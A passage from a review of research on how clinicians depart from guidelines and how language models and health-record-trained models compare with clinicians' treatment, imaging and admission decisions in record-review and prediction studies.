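To judge departures from the guidelines, Abaluck and colleagues needed to know which patients gain most from warfarin. They could not learn this from prescribing records alone, because doctors do not choose at random whom to treat. They therefore analysed eight randomised trials with a causal forest. This machine-learning method repeatedly splits patients into groups with similar characteristics, compares treated with untreated patients in each group, and averages the results. The team estimated that warfarin prevented about 10 strokes a year per 100 patients among those near the top of the range of benefit, and about 4 among those near the bottom. They found no conclusive evidence that the extra bleeding from warfarin differed between patients.

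They then applied these estimates to the veterans. The doctors showed little sign of favouring patients whose benefit was larger than the score implied, as they would have if they had departed from the score because they had better information. Overall, their choice of whom to treat was about as good as a random one.

Abaluck and colleagues also simulated some alternatives. Giving the same number of prescriptions to the patients with the highest CHADS2 scores would have prevented 18% more strokes for each bleed caused. A guideline that used everything the team had learned from the trials would have prevented 24% more. Making every doctor aware of the score, without making them follow it more strictly, would have prevented 1% more. In a 2022 draft of *Fixing Misallocation with Guidelines*, the team lowered the 18% and 24% to 14% and 22%, but still concluded that departures from guidelines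 generally left patients worse off.

To look for reasons the trials had not captured, the team added measures of frailty, bleeding risk and fall risk to their model of doctors' choices, but these explained very little. The result still depended on how much bleeding warfarin causes in patients already likely to bleed, which the trials could not show.

#### The second answer: it depends on the bleeding

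*Are Guidelines Worth Following?*, a 2025 presentation by the same five researchers (Abaluck, Agha and colleagues), reflects a change in their view. It reports that the veterans who stood to gain most from warfarin also tended to have the highest risk of bleeding without it. Overall, the veterans' average predicted risk of bleeding was 5.0%, compared with 2.7% in the trials' untreated groups.

An invented example shows why this matters. Suppose that a stroke and a major bleed are equally bad, and that warfarin has these effects:

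| Per 100 patients treated | High CHADS2 score | Low CHADS2 score |
|---|---|---|
| Strokes prevented | 6 | 3 |
| Extra bleeds, if warfarin adds the same number for everyone | 5 | 5 |
| Extra bleeds, if warfarin multiplies the existing risk | 8 | 2 |

If warfarin adds the same amount to every patient's risk of bleeding, it does more good than harm only in patients with high CHADS2 scores, as the guideline implies. If it multiplies the existing risk instead, only patients with low scores benefit overall, so using the score to choose whom to treat would select the wrong patients.

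Abaluck and colleagues simulated doctors who prescribed as the veterans' doctors did, under two assumptions about the extra bleeding caused by treatment. If the extra bleeding was unrelated to the benefit, none of the simulated doctors did better than the CHADS2 score. If it was proportional to a patient's existing bleeding risk, more than 90% did better than the score, and following the score could be worse than treating patients at random. The trials are too small to show which assumption is closer to the truth. The real doctors' prescribing suggests that they considered bleeding risk, which the score leaves out.

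The two analyses used the same health system's patients and the same trial database, yet they reached nearly opposite conclusions about the doctors. Even with eight trials and more than 100,000 patients, nobody can yet say whether the doctors' unwritten judgment was mostly knowledge or noise. This is also a problem for studies that compare models with a reference standard. If researchers had scored a model against the CHADS2 guideline, they might have given it a higher score for following a rule that was worse than chance. Later studies that score imaging orders against guidelines call for the same caution.

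#### Mistakes that a model would copy

Some of the doctors' reasons for withholding warfarin were poor on either assumption. The 2020 paper cites a survey in which physicians estimated the rate of brain haemorrhage on warfarin at more than ten times the rate found in research. It also cites evidence that doctors changed their prescribing after one of their own patients bled on an anticoagulant, although one patient's bleed is a very poor guide to the next patient's risk. A model that predicted these doctors' decisions perfectly would reproduce their overreaction, and it would get a perfect score in a study that treated recorded decisions as the correct answers.

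Pooling many doctors' decisions may remove some of the noise. In a summary of *Are Guidelines Worth Following?*, Chan reports that ranking patients by how likely doctors in general were to treat them did better than strict adherence to the known guidelines, when the team judged each rule by its worst outcome. One doctor's scare after a recent bleed has little effect on a ranking drawn from thousands of doctors, but the judgments most of them share remain, including errors such as an inflated fear of brain haemorrhage. A model trained on records learns a similar pooled pattern, which is a reason to expect its order lists to be of some use. However, nobody has yet shown that patients do better when doctors follow the pooled ranking.

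### Doctors who know the guideline and still depart from it

Knowing more medicine does not seem to make people follow guidelines more closely. *A Taste of Their Own Medicine* (Finkelstein, Persson and colleagues, 2022) used Swedish administrative data to study adherence to 63 medication guidelines. Adherence was 54.4% among patients with no doctor in the family, and 3.8 percentage points lower among otherwise similar patients who were doctors or doctors' close relatives. If ignorance were the main obstacle, the doctors and their relatives should have had higher adherence. The study did not link adherence to health, so they may have had good medical reasons to depart from the guidelines, or they may just have felt freer to do as they liked.

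*Education of healthcare professionals to improve guideline adherence in atrial fibrillation* (Kotecha, Bunting and colleagues, 2025) tested whether teaching doctors makes them follow guidelines more closely. The researchers recruited 1,732 patients at 70 centres in six European countries, then randomly assigned half the centres to a 16-week course, on which staff spent an average of nine hours online. They measured adherence to the European guideline's strongest recommendations on what doctors should do and what they should avoid.

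| Adherence | Taught centres, before | Taught centres, after | Other centres, before | Other centres, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stroke prevention | 63.4% | 67.5% | 58.6% | 60.9% |
| Control of heart rhythm | 21.4% | 33.9% | 20.4% | 22.9% |

The course clearly improved rhythm control, but two-thirds of patients at the taught centres still did not receive care that followed the guideline. The difference between the groups in stroke prevention could be due to chance. About 89% of patients were already taking an anticoagulant when they joined the trial, so many of the failures in stroke prevention must have involved something other than a missing prescription. Measured adherence depends heavily on how much researchers require before they count care as correct, and so does a model's score when they grade its plan against a guideline.

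### Variation between clinicians

For more than fifty years, researchers have found that patients with the same condition receive markedly different care depending on which clinician they see. Ostrovsky, Haran and Novack (2026) note in a review that this variation has been documented in nearly every field of medicine, and that decades of efforts to standardise care have not eliminated it. They call the variation unwarranted, which is a fair description when a doctor stops prescribing warfarin after one bad experience, but less so when two doctors differ because the evidence is weak or their patients want different things. Researchers cannot distinguish these cases just by counting which patients received which treatment.

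Abaluck and colleagues found that doctors treating atrial fibrillation differed widely in how readily they prescribed an anticoagulant, even after allowing for each patient's expected benefit and bleeding risk. The same doctor's decisions may also vary. A general practitioner quoted in *How Knowledge Is Constructed and Exchanged in Virtual Communities of Physicians* describes mindlines as "diffuse, often bending sets of influences" whose effect changes from day to day. These differences limit how often any model can match recorded decisions.

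Ostrovsky and colleagues recall that AI seemed to promise a fix for inconsistent decisions, because an algorithm would give everyone the same answer. That would help when one answer is better than the others and the algorithm gives it, but some decisions have no answer that every reasonable doctor would accept.

### Dilemmas that divide physicians

*Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, by Chandak and co-authors, presents 50 cases that each offer two defensible options, such as keeping a psychiatric patient in hospital against the patient's will or letting the patient leave. The team labelled whether each option promotes, violates or doesn't affect each of four values from medical ethics: autonomy (respecting the patient's wishes), beneficence (doing good), nonmaleficence (avoiding harm) and justice (fairness to everyone affected). Twenty-five American physicians chose an option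 in every case. In 24 of the 50 cases, no more than 70% of the physicians chose the same option. Their agreement beyond chance was 0.24 on Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two judges. The team designed the cases to be hard, so the figure doesn't measure disagreement over routine orders.

The team used the choices of the physicians and 12 language models to estimate how much weight each gave to the four values, with the weights adding up to 100%. If someone repeatedly chooses the option that respects the patient's wishes, even when it is less safe, the regression assigns more weight to autonomy. As a group, the physicians gave autonomy a weight of 43.7%. Eight models had priorities within the range found among individual physicians. The other four, GPT-5.2, Grok 4, Kimi K2 and Perplexity's Sonar Pro, fell outside that range and gave autonomy only 6% to 13%.

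The exact weights are less certain than the comparison with physicians. When other physicians relabelled the cases, they agreed with each other on only 59% of the labels. With the new labels, the top value stayed the same for 6 of the 12 models, but GPT-5.2, Grok 4 and Sonar Pro were still the furthest from the physicians. The physicians were volunteers, mainly from academic hospitals. The results apply only to the model versions tested, several of which have since been replaced.

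The models' choices depended on the values at stake in each case. Reversing those values changed 23% of the answers, while rewording the case changed fewer than 9% and asking again without changes altered 3%. The models also usually discussed the values on both sides before choosing. But a doctor with unusual priorities affects only that doctor's patients, who can ask for a second opinion. Because a model rarely varies its answer, its priorities would shape the advice to every patient in a hospital that relied on it.

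The role assigned in a prompt can also change the priorities reflected in a model's answer. Harvard Magazine's *AI is Making Medical Decisions* (2025) describes a test of an older model, GPT-4, on the case of a short boy with low growth hormone. Given the same facts, the model recommended treatment when asked to answer as a children's hormone specialist, but gave a scientific rationale for refusing to pay when asked to answer as an insurer's representative.

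Telling a model what the patient wants changes its advice less than its own explanation suggests. Basu (2026), in *The Value Sensitivity Gap*, added statements such as a preference for quality of life over length of life to two cases and gave them to four models. Every response to these prompts stated that the patient's values had been taken into account. The models also rated how aggressive their recommended treatment was on a five-point scale, and the average shift ranged from 0.5 points for Gemini 3 Pro to 1.1 for DeepSeek-R1. DeepSeek-R1's ratings always shifted in the direction the patient's statement implied, but Gemini 3 Pro's did so only 62.5% of the time. The study used two cases and ran each prompt once, so it is weak evidence for ranking the models. A small shift may also be right when the patient's preference has little bearing on the decision, and no clinician judged how far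 the advice should have moved.

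## Record reviews: what models recommend against what clinicians did

In a record review, researchers cut off a real patient's file just before a clinician made a decision, ask a model what to do next, and compare its answer with what the clinician did. Because the decisions are in the past, researchers can test thousands of cases without affecting anyone's care. Most of these studies ask the model what should be done but score it on whether it predicted what the clinician did, so some of the disagreement they find is unrelated to medical skill.

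### Emergency visits in San Francisco

Williams, Miao and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the use of large language models to provide clinical recommendations*, asked GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4-turbo whether emergency patients should be admitted, have a scan or X-ray, or receive antibiotics. They gave the models only the history and physical examination from the emergency doctor's first note. For each question, they sampled 10,000 visits, half with the action on record and half without, from 251,401 adult visits to one university emergency department between 2012 and 2023.

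GPT-3.5-turbo almost always recommended admission, imaging and antibiotics. With the simplest prompt, its sensitivity was at least 96% on all three questions, but its specificity was between 7% and 21%. GPT-4-turbo recommended admission for 4,986 of the 5,000 patients whom doctors had admitted, and also for 3,778 of the 5,000 whom they had not. Its specificity was higher for imaging, at 46%. It tended to under-recommend antibiotics, with a specificity of 86% but a sensitivity of only 63%. Telling GPT-4-turbo to suggest admission only "if absolutely required" raised its specificity on that question from 24% to 40%.

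Emergency departments don't admit exactly half their patients, so the team also drew a sample of 1,000 visits at the hospital's usual rates. A resident (a doctor in specialist training) with two years of postgraduate experience answered the same questions from the same extracts. The table gives the results for the simplest prompt. The kappas and the row for a fixed answer are calculated from the paper's published counts.

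| Per 1,000 visits | Admission | Imaging | Antibiotics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients who had it | 238 | 630 | 172 |
| Resident recommended it | 230 | 636 | 238 |
| GPT-4-turbo recommended it | 805 | 750 | 223 |
| Resident's concordance with the record | 83% | 79% | 78% |
| GPT-4-turbo's concordance | 43% | 74% | 82% |
| Concordance from always giving the commoner answer | 76% | 63% | 83% |
| Resident's kappa | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.34 |
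| GPT-4-turbo's kappa | 0.14 | 0.41 | 0.43 |

GPT-4-turbo did far worse on admission decisions than a rule of admitting nobody. It beat the resident on antibiotic decisions, but a rule of never prescribing antibiotics would have done so too. The model's kappa on antibiotics was still slightly higher than the resident's.

The resident's answers make this study more informative than most, because the resident had no more information about the patients than the models did. Neither could see the patient, the later test results or the number of free beds. The resident still matched 83% of the admission decisions, so missing information can't explain most of GPT-4-turbo's shortfall. A doctor who has worked in hospitals knows roughly how many emergency patients go home, but the prompt didn't include that information. The comparison depends largely on one resident's answers. A senior emergency physician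 who answered for a tenth of the sample agreed with the resident 79% of the time.

Later models have done better on similar questions, at least when the cases are written scenarios. In *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026), physicians and models decided whether patients could manage at home, needed to see a clinician in person, or needed medical resources such as tests. Most of the models were about as accurate as the physicians, and GPT-4o was slightly more accurate. Several other models recommended self-care much less often than the clinicians did. The correct answers came from a majority vote of clinicians, so the results are weak evidence of how well the models would match decisions in a real department.

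### A lean towards more treatment

Newer models than those Williams and colleagues tested also tend to recommend more care than clinicians gave. *The Influence of Patient Persona and Affective Framing on Management Recommendations* (Narayan, Mariajoseph and colleagues, 2026) studied 67 patients referred to a hospital service in Melbourne in 2025. Each had at least one unruptured brain aneurysm, a bulge in an artery that may bleed or may never cause trouble. Surgeons can clip it shut or fill it with coils through a catheter, but both procedures carry risks. The hospital's team of specialists had recommended observation for 49 patients and treatment for 18.

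The researchers gave the cases to three models, ran each prompt five times and took the majority answer. One prompt described the patient as a clinician would. The other three gave the same facts in the patient's own voice: one was neutral, one added anxiety about treatment, and one added anxiety about going untreated.

| | Recommended treatment, clinician's description (of 67) | Kappa with the team, across prompts | Significant lean |
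|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.4 | 29 | 0.42 to 0.46 | Overtreatment with all four prompts |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 32 | 0.40 to 0.47 | Overtreatment with the clinician's description only |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23 | 0.34 to 0.51 | None |
| Specialist team | 18 | | |

The team used McNemar's test, which counts only the cases where two sides disagree, to check whether the disagreements ran mostly one way. Every significant result was towards overtreatment. Claude also recommended treatment more often than the specialists, though with 67 patients the difference could be due to chance. Raw concordance ranged from 72% to 80%, compared with the 73% that recommending observation for everyone would have scored.

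Claude's top kappa of 0.51 leaves out seven patients, because the analysis excluded cases in which a model gave no definite recommendation. When the patient expressed fear of treatment, Claude gave no definite recommendation for 13 patients.

Most recommendations stayed the same when the prompt changed. When the added anxiety changed the type of treatment recommended, it moved the recommendation away from the specialists' choice 18 times and towards it 10 times. In seven cases, Gemini stopped recommending treatment only because the patient, rather than a clinician, described the aneurysm. A record review that uses only clinical descriptions may therefore misjudge the advice patients get at home.

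Overuse can also take the form of extra tests. Buhr, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Augmenting Head and Neck Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Recommendations*, ran two small models on an ordinary laptop in a German hospital to keep patient data inside the building. At a tumour board, surgeons, oncologists, radiologists and others agree on a cancer patient's treatment. This board discussed 17 patients and reached its decisions as usual before seeing the models' recommendations. The study was therefore prospective, but the comparison was the same as in a record review.

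The model gemma-3-12b agreed with the board on whether treatment should aim at a cure or at relief in 94% of the 17 cases, and gpt-oss-20b agreed in 59%. The board aimed at a cure in 15 cases, so always answering "cure" would have scored 88%. On the first-line treatment, gemma-3-12b matched the board in only 35% of cases and gpt-oss-20b in only 41%.

All ten of gpt-oss-20b's clear answers on the aim of treatment agreed with the board's. Its low score came from the other seven cases, in which it suggested more examinations instead of making a recommendation. It mentioned PET-CT, a scan that shows active tumour tissue throughout the body, for 13 patients. The board requested the scan for one patient, and one other had already had it. Buhr and colleagues suggest that training rewards models for reducing uncertainty, while nothing in the prompt makes them consider delay, radiation or cost. This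 explanation is plausible, but the study did not test it.

The main treatments for stroke are a clot-dissolving drug and thrombectomy, which removes the clot through a catheter. In *GPT-4 as a Clinical Decision Support Tool in Ischemic Stroke Management*, Shmilovitch, Katson and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4 the files of 100 consecutive stroke patients at an Israeli hospital and had it score each treatment from 1 to 7. Its average scores separated treated from untreated patients fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.80 overall and 0.94 for thrombectomy alone. In 11 cases, GPT-4 favoured the clot-dissolving drug but a stroke specialist who reviewed the files did not.

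When the team converted the scores to yes-or-no answers, 22 of GPT-4's answers differed from the hospital's recorded decision on whether to treat. Recommending treatment in every case would also have produced 22 mismatches, since the hospital treated 78 of the 100.

Models often recommend more care than clinicians gave, but not always. GPT-4-turbo, for example, tended not to recommend antibiotics. The extra care would not necessarily have been wasted. The aneurysm study compared the models with specialists' judgment, and nobody yet knows which of the 49 patients under observation will have a bleed.

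### Messy files or missing knowledge

A model can fail on a real patient's file because it doesn't know the relevant medicine, or because it can't find the important facts among pages of reports. Roeschl, Hoffmann and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Limitations of Large Language Models in Clinical Practice Guideline–Concordant Treatment*, tried to distinguish these two causes using the files of 80 patients in Berlin with severe aortic stenosis, a narrowing of the valve through which blood leaves the heart. A team of heart specialists had chosen open surgery for 24 patients and a new valve delivered by catheter for 56. The European guideline bases this choice mainly on age, surgical risk, other illnesses and anatomy.

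The researchers tested a range of models with four kinds of input, repeating each question ten times:

- the original discharge letters and test reports
- the original reports plus a summary of the guideline
- a short case summary written by physicians
- the case summary plus the guideline summary

With the original reports, kappa ranged from −0.47 to 0.22, where a negative value means less agreement than expected by chance. Adding the guideline made little difference for most models. Replacing the reports with case summaries substantially improved agreement for most models, and using the summaries with the guideline gave the best results, with kappas up to 0.63.

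So most of the models seem to have had more trouble with the reports than with the guideline. DeepSeek-R1 was the exception. Its kappa on the original reports rose from 0.22 to 0.40 when the researchers added the guideline, which suggests that a more capable model can use extra knowledge even when the input is messy. The length of the reports may be part of the problem. Roeschl and colleagues cite an experiment by Levy and others in which models' reasoning performance fell by 26% when the input grew from 250 to 3,000 tokens.

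Physicians wrote the summaries by filling in a template with the characteristics listed in the heart team's own protocol, including surgical risk scores. The original reports given to the models did not include that protocol. Besides being shorter, the summaries may therefore have added facts, and they certainly showed the models which facts the specialists thought important. The experiment can't separate the improvement due to this help from the improvement due to tidier writing.

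Some failures were hallucinations. PaLM 2 recommended the catheter valve for a 56-year-old man at very low surgical risk, even though the guideline was in its prompt. Its stated reasons were that he was severely frail and had already had heart surgery, but neither was true. BioGPT, a model trained on biomedical papers, responded to another patient's file by describing in detail an operation the patient never had.

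A simple flowchart based on the guideline did about as well as the best language models once physicians had written the summaries. Extracting the facts is usually the laborious part, so a model that needs a physician to do it first saves little work. But the free text in a file can help the models. In the Berlin study, GPT-4 correctly chose surgery for one patient after finding an enlarged aorta in the CT report. In the stroke study, GPT-4's AUROC fell from 0.80 to 0.70 when Shmilovitch and colleagues removed the written account of how the patient had presented.

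The Berlin specialists had followed the guideline closely, according to the researchers' review. A high kappa in this study therefore reflects agreement with both the specialists and the guideline, so it can't show which one a model would follow if they conflicted. The reports were also in German, which may have made the task harder for models trained mainly on English.

### How often clinicians match one another

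The less often specialists agree with each other, the better a kappa of 0.5 is. In *Widely Available Large Language Models Are Not a Reliable Source*, Oudintsov, Bahlawane and colleagues (2025) asked six orthopaedic surgeons at one Berlin hospital to choose among five treatments for a first shoulder dislocation in each of 40 cases. All six chose the same treatment in only 15% of cases. The three shoulder specialists agreed with each other in 32.5% of cases, and the three residents in 35%.

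A model could match any one surgeon in more than 15% of cases, because it is harder for all six surgeons to agree than for a model to agree with one of them. Suppose each surgeon independently has the same chance of picking the most popular treatment in every case. For all six to pick it 15% of the time, that chance would have to be about 73%, because 0.73⁶ is about 0.15. A model that always named the most popular treatment would then match any one surgeon in about 73% of cases.

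The surgeons judged invented patients whose characteristics the researchers had mostly drawn at random, and some combinations may have been stranger than any seen in a clinic. The study's results for the language model are of little interest now, because it tested the old ChatGPT 3.5, which gave the same answer in two sessions only 70% of the time.

In the stroke study, a specialist reviewed the files of 100 real patients without knowing what had happened to them, and matched the recorded decision on whether to treat in 82 cases. The specialist fully agreed on the exact treatment in 61 cases (kappa 0.51). The specialist's 82 is a more realistic ceiling than 100 for GPT-4, which matched the decision on whether to treat in 78 cases.

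### Scans scored against a guideline

Record reviews can also score clinicians and models against an outside standard. *Evaluating acute image ordering for real-world patient cases via language model alignment* (Yao, Chae and colleagues, 2025) used the American College of Radiology's Appropriateness Criteria, the guideline that favours CT for the man with suspected appendicitis. In a survey the paper cites, fewer than 1% of physicians named the guideline as their first resource when ordering a scan.

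The records came from 100 admissions to a Boston hospital between 2008 and 2019. The team cut the admission notes down to the relevant history and vital signs, and had 117 cases left after excluding those that the guideline did not cover or that had not come through the emergency department. Each case then went through four steps:

1. The model read the shortened note and picked the best match from the guideline's 224 topics, such as "Suspected Pulmonary Embolism".
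2. An ordinary computer program looked up the scans that the guideline recommends for that topic.
3. The researchers read the full discharge summary to find out which scans the patient's clinicians had ordered.
4. They compared both sets of scans with the best choice, as agreed by two radiologists and two final-year medical students.

| | Accuracy against the reference | Scans per case |
|---|---|---|
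| Claude Sonnet 3.5 with lookup | 58.0% | 1.83 |
| Llama 3 with lookup | 61.5% | 1.54 |
| Clinicians | 39.3% | 1.41 |

Accuracy here is the share of recommended scans that are appropriate according to the reference. A list with one appropriate scan and one inappropriate scan would score 50%.

#### What the figures measure

Much of the models' success came from the guideline lookup that the researchers built into the system. In a separate test on summaries of about 1,600 cases, Yao and colleagues asked Claude to name a scan directly. It did far worse than when it only had to pick a topic, recommending more unnecessary scans and missing more necessary ones. The 58.0% is therefore weak evidence that text-trained models lean towards guidelines by themselves, since Claude often departed from the guideline without the lookup.

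On a scale from 0% (no shared scans) to 100% (identical lists), each model's orders overlapped with the clinicians' by about 10%, while the two models' orders overlapped with each other by 65.5%. The models' lists were similar partly because the study's design automatically gives the same scans to models that pick the same topic. The overlap with clinicians may be low partly because the guideline distinguishes 1,150 imaging studies, so two orders for the same part of the body can count as different.

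Human scores from another part of the paper suggest how strict the scoring can be. Twenty-three medical students and seven emergency residents chose from the full list of 1,150 studies for 50 simulated patients, at about one patient a minute. They were right 15.8% of the time without help and 25.0% of the time when they could see Claude's suggestions.

The clinicians and the models differed mainly over which scan to order. They were about equally good at deciding whether to scan at all, with F1 scores between 92.5% and 94.4%. Despite these high scores, both groups seem to have ordered scans in most of the cases where the guideline called for none. Yao and colleagues report that Claude and Llama each ordered unnecessary imaging in 6.9% of all cases and the clinicians in 7.8%. The published rates imply that the guideline called for no imaging in only 11 cases, and that each model ordered a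 scan in 8 of them and the clinicians in 9. Eleven cases are too few to show whether the models would reduce unnecessary scanning.

#### The significance tests

The paper's significance tests don't fit its accuracy figures. It reports a p-value of 0.044 for Claude's lead over the clinicians and 0.099 for Llama's, so only Claude's lead counts as significant, even though it is smaller. McNemar's test can produce a reversal like this because it depends on how many cases only one side got right. But if each case is scored simply as right or wrong, Llama was right in 72 cases and the clinicians in 46, so Llama's p-value can't be higher than about 0.02, however those cases overlap.

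The accuracy score allows partial credit, which McNemar's test can't use, so the researchers may have run the test on a different measure. Either way, the p-values aren't evidence that only Claude beat the clinicians. Both models' leads over the clinicians are large for a sample of 117, although some cases came from the same admission.

#### Whether the patients would have been better off

In the study, a model with a lookup table matched a radiology guideline more closely than a group of Boston clinicians did. The study did not compare outcomes, so it can't show who chose better for the patients. The design also put the clinicians at a disadvantage. The lookup used the 2024 version of the guideline, five or more years after the clinicians placed their orders. The list of their orders came from the full discharge summary, so it could include scans for problems that emerged after the admission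 note was written.

The lookup also simplified the guideline. For suspected pulmonary embolism (a clot in the lung), the guideline recommends no imaging if the risk is low or intermediate and a blood test called D-dimer is negative. The researchers kept only one version of each topic, and for pulmonary embolism they chose the high-risk patient who needs a scan. They acknowledge that the guideline may also be a poor fit for patients with several illnesses. As with the CHADS2 score for atrial fibrillation, matching a rule more closely is an improvement only if the rule suits the patients.

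Other studies have found that doctors can disagree with advice that follows a guideline. In *Enhancing predictive modeling for respiratory support with LLM-driven guideline adherence*, three critical care physicians reviewed a model's recommendations on breathing support in 20 cases. They judged 95% of the recommendations consistent with the guidelines but agreed with only 65%. In six cases the model had left out something clinically important, and in three its explanation contained a significant error.

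ecancer's *LLM treatment advice agrees with physician recommendations in early stage HCC* reports that closer agreement between the models' advice and the treatment patients received was associated with longer survival in early liver cancer but shorter survival in advanced disease. The models' advice depended more on the size and number of tumours, while physicians gave priority to liver function. Following the models' advice might have harmed patients whose livers were too weak for the treatment, but patients whose doctors agreed with the models may also have differed in other ways that affected survival.

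### What the record leaves out

Patient records omit many of the reasons for a decision, or include them in a form that a model does not weigh as a doctor would. One patient in the stroke study had cancer of the larynx and cognitive decline. The patient was eligible for treatment under the guidelines, and GPT-4 favoured it, but the specialist decided against it because the patient was receiving palliative care and had a short life expectancy. In another case, GPT-4 followed the guideline and advised against thrombectomy for a 96-year-old, but the specialist chose it, citing good results in similar patients.

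In *From Triage to Discharge*, Srirag, Joshi and colleagues (2026) surveyed 46 papers on language processing for emergency care. They warn that tests of triage, the sorting of patients by urgency on arrival, typically use notes that clinicians completed later in the visit. These notes may include findings that the triage nurse did not have, which makes the models look more accurate than they would be in actual triage. Twenty-four of the papers relied on past records, and only one collected its data during live care. None reported using a system in an emergency department.

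The samples are often very small. The tumour board study had 17 patients, so the 95% confidence interval is 71% to 100% for the 94% agreement and 33% to 82% for the 59%. The models also go out of date quickly. The largest study here used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4-turbo, and the imaging study used models from 2024. Small models that run inside a hospital may not represent the best available at the time.

Asking doctors to judge the answers avoids assuming that the recorded decisions were correct, but it can introduce a different bias. In *Evaluating Locally Run Large Language Models*, a study of ear, nose and throat outpatients, specialists rated 1% of the original doctors' recommendations as potentially unsafe, compared with 32% to 54% of those from three small models. The specialists could also tell which answers came from a machine at least 97% of the time, so they were effectively unblinded. This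 may have biased their ratings, although the models' advice may well have been worse.

The recorded decision may also be wrong. After reading GPT-4's explanations in the 20 cases where they had disagreed, the stroke specialist preferred the model's recommendation in three and found it acceptable in two more. In the German tumour board study, gemma-3-12b flagged an incidental finding on one patient's CT scan that nobody had followed up, and the board added the missing examination to its plan. A record review that treated the board's original decision as correct would have given the model no credit for this.

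## Prediction studies: models trained on health records compared with models trained on text

The models in the record reviews had learned medicine mainly from text and received the patient's file only in the prompt. Other researchers train models on patient files, so that the models learn which orders tend to follow which complaints. In theory, these models should predict orders better than text-trained ones, but most studies compare them only with a hospital's own checklists or with simpler programs trained on the same records.

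### Order lists learned at Stanford

Hospital software often offers doctors order sets, which are lists of tests, drugs and other orders that a committee has written for a common situation, such as admission for pneumonia. *ClinicNet* (Wang, Sullivan and colleagues, 2020) trained a neural network to predict orders at Stanford's hospital and compared it with these lists. The network, which is not a language model, takes as input counts of how often each of about 6,200 items (orders, diagnoses, laboratory results and so on) appeared in a patient's record in the past day, week and month and at any earlier time. For each of 1,639 possible orders, it outputs the probability that a doctor will place that order in the next 24 hours.

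The data came from 57,624 patients in hospital between 2008 and 2014. The team trained the network on entries from before 2011 and tested it on other patients' entries from after 2011. To compare it with order sets, they looked at each time a doctor had ordered something from an order set and counted every item in that set as a prediction. They chose a cut-off for ClinicNet that gave it about the same recall (sensitivity) as the order sets.

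| | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital order sets | 15% | 46% | 0.23 |
| Logistic regression on the same records | 20% | 47% | 0.29 |
| ClinicNet | 32% | 47% | 0.38 |

Doctors ordered about 32 of every 100 items that ClinicNet listed, compared with 15 of every 100 on the order sets. Some of the order sets' low precision is deliberate, because they are meant partly to offer choices, and a committee may include options that few patients need. ClinicNet's lists still left out more than half of what the doctors ordered.

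ClinicNet also predicted which of 610 order sets a doctor would use. Simply ranking the sets by how often they were used for the patient's admission diagnosis gave a slightly higher AUROC, 0.975 against 0.960. But ClinicNet had higher precision averaged over all cut-offs, 0.31 against 0.20. Wang and colleagues give more weight to precision because a doctor looks only at the top few suggestions, while AUROC also depends on how a model ranks the hundreds of irrelevant sets at the bottom of the list.

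In 2018, a Stanford group examined whether lists learned from clinicians' habits drift away from good medicine by comparing them with guidelines for six common admission diagnoses. The group also studied whose habits a model should learn from. Among 1,822 clinicians, they identified 397 whose patients died less often than expected within 30 days of admission. They trained one model on those clinicians' patients and another on the patients of clinicians in general.

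| Source of the order list | AUROC against guidelines, range over six diagnoses | Mean AUROC against orders for patients who did better than expected |
|---|---|---|
| All clinicians | 0.86 to 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Low-mortality clinicians only | 0.79 to 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Hospital order sets, written by hand | 0.65 to 0.77 | 0.78 |

The lists learned from all clinicians' practice were closer to the guidelines than the lists that committees had written. Pooling many doctors' decisions probably cancelled out some of their individual habits. The advantage over the lists learned from low-mortality clinicians is less impressive than it looks, because the model for all clinicians was trained on 5,230 patients and the model for low-mortality clinicians on only 1,046. AUROC may also favour a ranked list over a fixed one. Wang and colleagues left AUROC out for order sets in *ClinicNet* because a fixed list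 has only one cut-off. The comparison also did not test whether patients would do better if their doctors used the learned lists.

### How Curiosity simulates a patient's future

ClinicNet predicts one day ahead at one hospital. Epic Systems, an American supplier of health-record software, has built a far larger model that generates sequences of future events. *Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale* (Waxler, Blazek and colleagues, 2025) calls the model Comet, and Epic later renamed it Curiosity. The data come from Cosmos, a collection of de-identified records from 310 health systems. After filtering, they contained 115 billion events from 118 million adults, encoded as 151 billion tokens.

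The man with suspected appendicitis would pass through the model roughly as follows:

1. A program puts the events in his record in order of time, after a few tokens for his sex, race and age group.
2. It translates each event into tokens from a fixed vocabulary of 7,105. His visit opens with a header of tokens for "emergency", the department and the complaint of abdominal pain. His white-cell count takes two tokens, one for the test and one for the tenth of all results in which his falls. A procedure such as a CT takes one token, and a drug or a diagnosis takes up to three. Other tokens mark the passage of time, in steps from a few minutes to six months.
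3. During training, the model predicts each token from the ones before it, just as a language model predicts words. Waxler and colleagues used the design of Qwen2, a language model, but started from random numbers, so their model had learned nothing from text.
4. To make a forecast, the model reads his record up to the present and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The program draws one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the record and repeats the process until the simulated visit ends.
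5. The program runs the simulation many times and counts. If 13 of 20 simulated visits include a CT, the forecast is 65%.

The same simulations can predict many other outcomes, such as how long he will stay or whether he will come back within a month, without further training for each one.

This model would lack much of the information that a chatbot gets from a written description of the man. The training data contain no doctors' notes or free-text reports, so the model would have no record that his pain had moved from his navel to the lower right. The first version had no vital signs either. The order of events can also be artificial, because Cosmos stores the date of a diagnosis but not the time, and the program usually places the diagnosis straight after the visit's header. A simulated patient may therefore receive a diagnosis of appendicitis before the scan that finds it.

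Waxler and colleagues tested three sizes of model on 78 tasks, using patients held out of the training data. The largest, with a billion parameters, generally matched or beat models the team had trained separately for each task. For readmission within 30 days of discharge, its AUROC was 0.770, compared with 0.718 for the best task-specific model. It did worse than the task-specific models on all eight forecasts of complications in patients treated for high cholesterol, and the team could not explain why.

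### Predicting the orders of a single visit

The task closest to predicting a clinician's next steps is simulating a single visit. Waxler and colleagues sampled 10,000 each of office visits, emergency visits and admissions through the emergency department. For each one, the model received the patient's history and the header of the new visit, then simulated the visit 20 times. A predicted diagnosis, laboratory test, drug or procedure counted as correct only if its exact code appeared in the real visit.

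For comparison, the team filled the visit with events from the patient's past. This is a sensible check, because a patient who takes the same blood-pressure tablet every year is easy to predict. They scored both methods by the area under the precision–recall curve (PR-AUC), which summarises precision across all levels of recall. A perfect score is 1, and, as with F1, correctly leaving out a code earns no credit.

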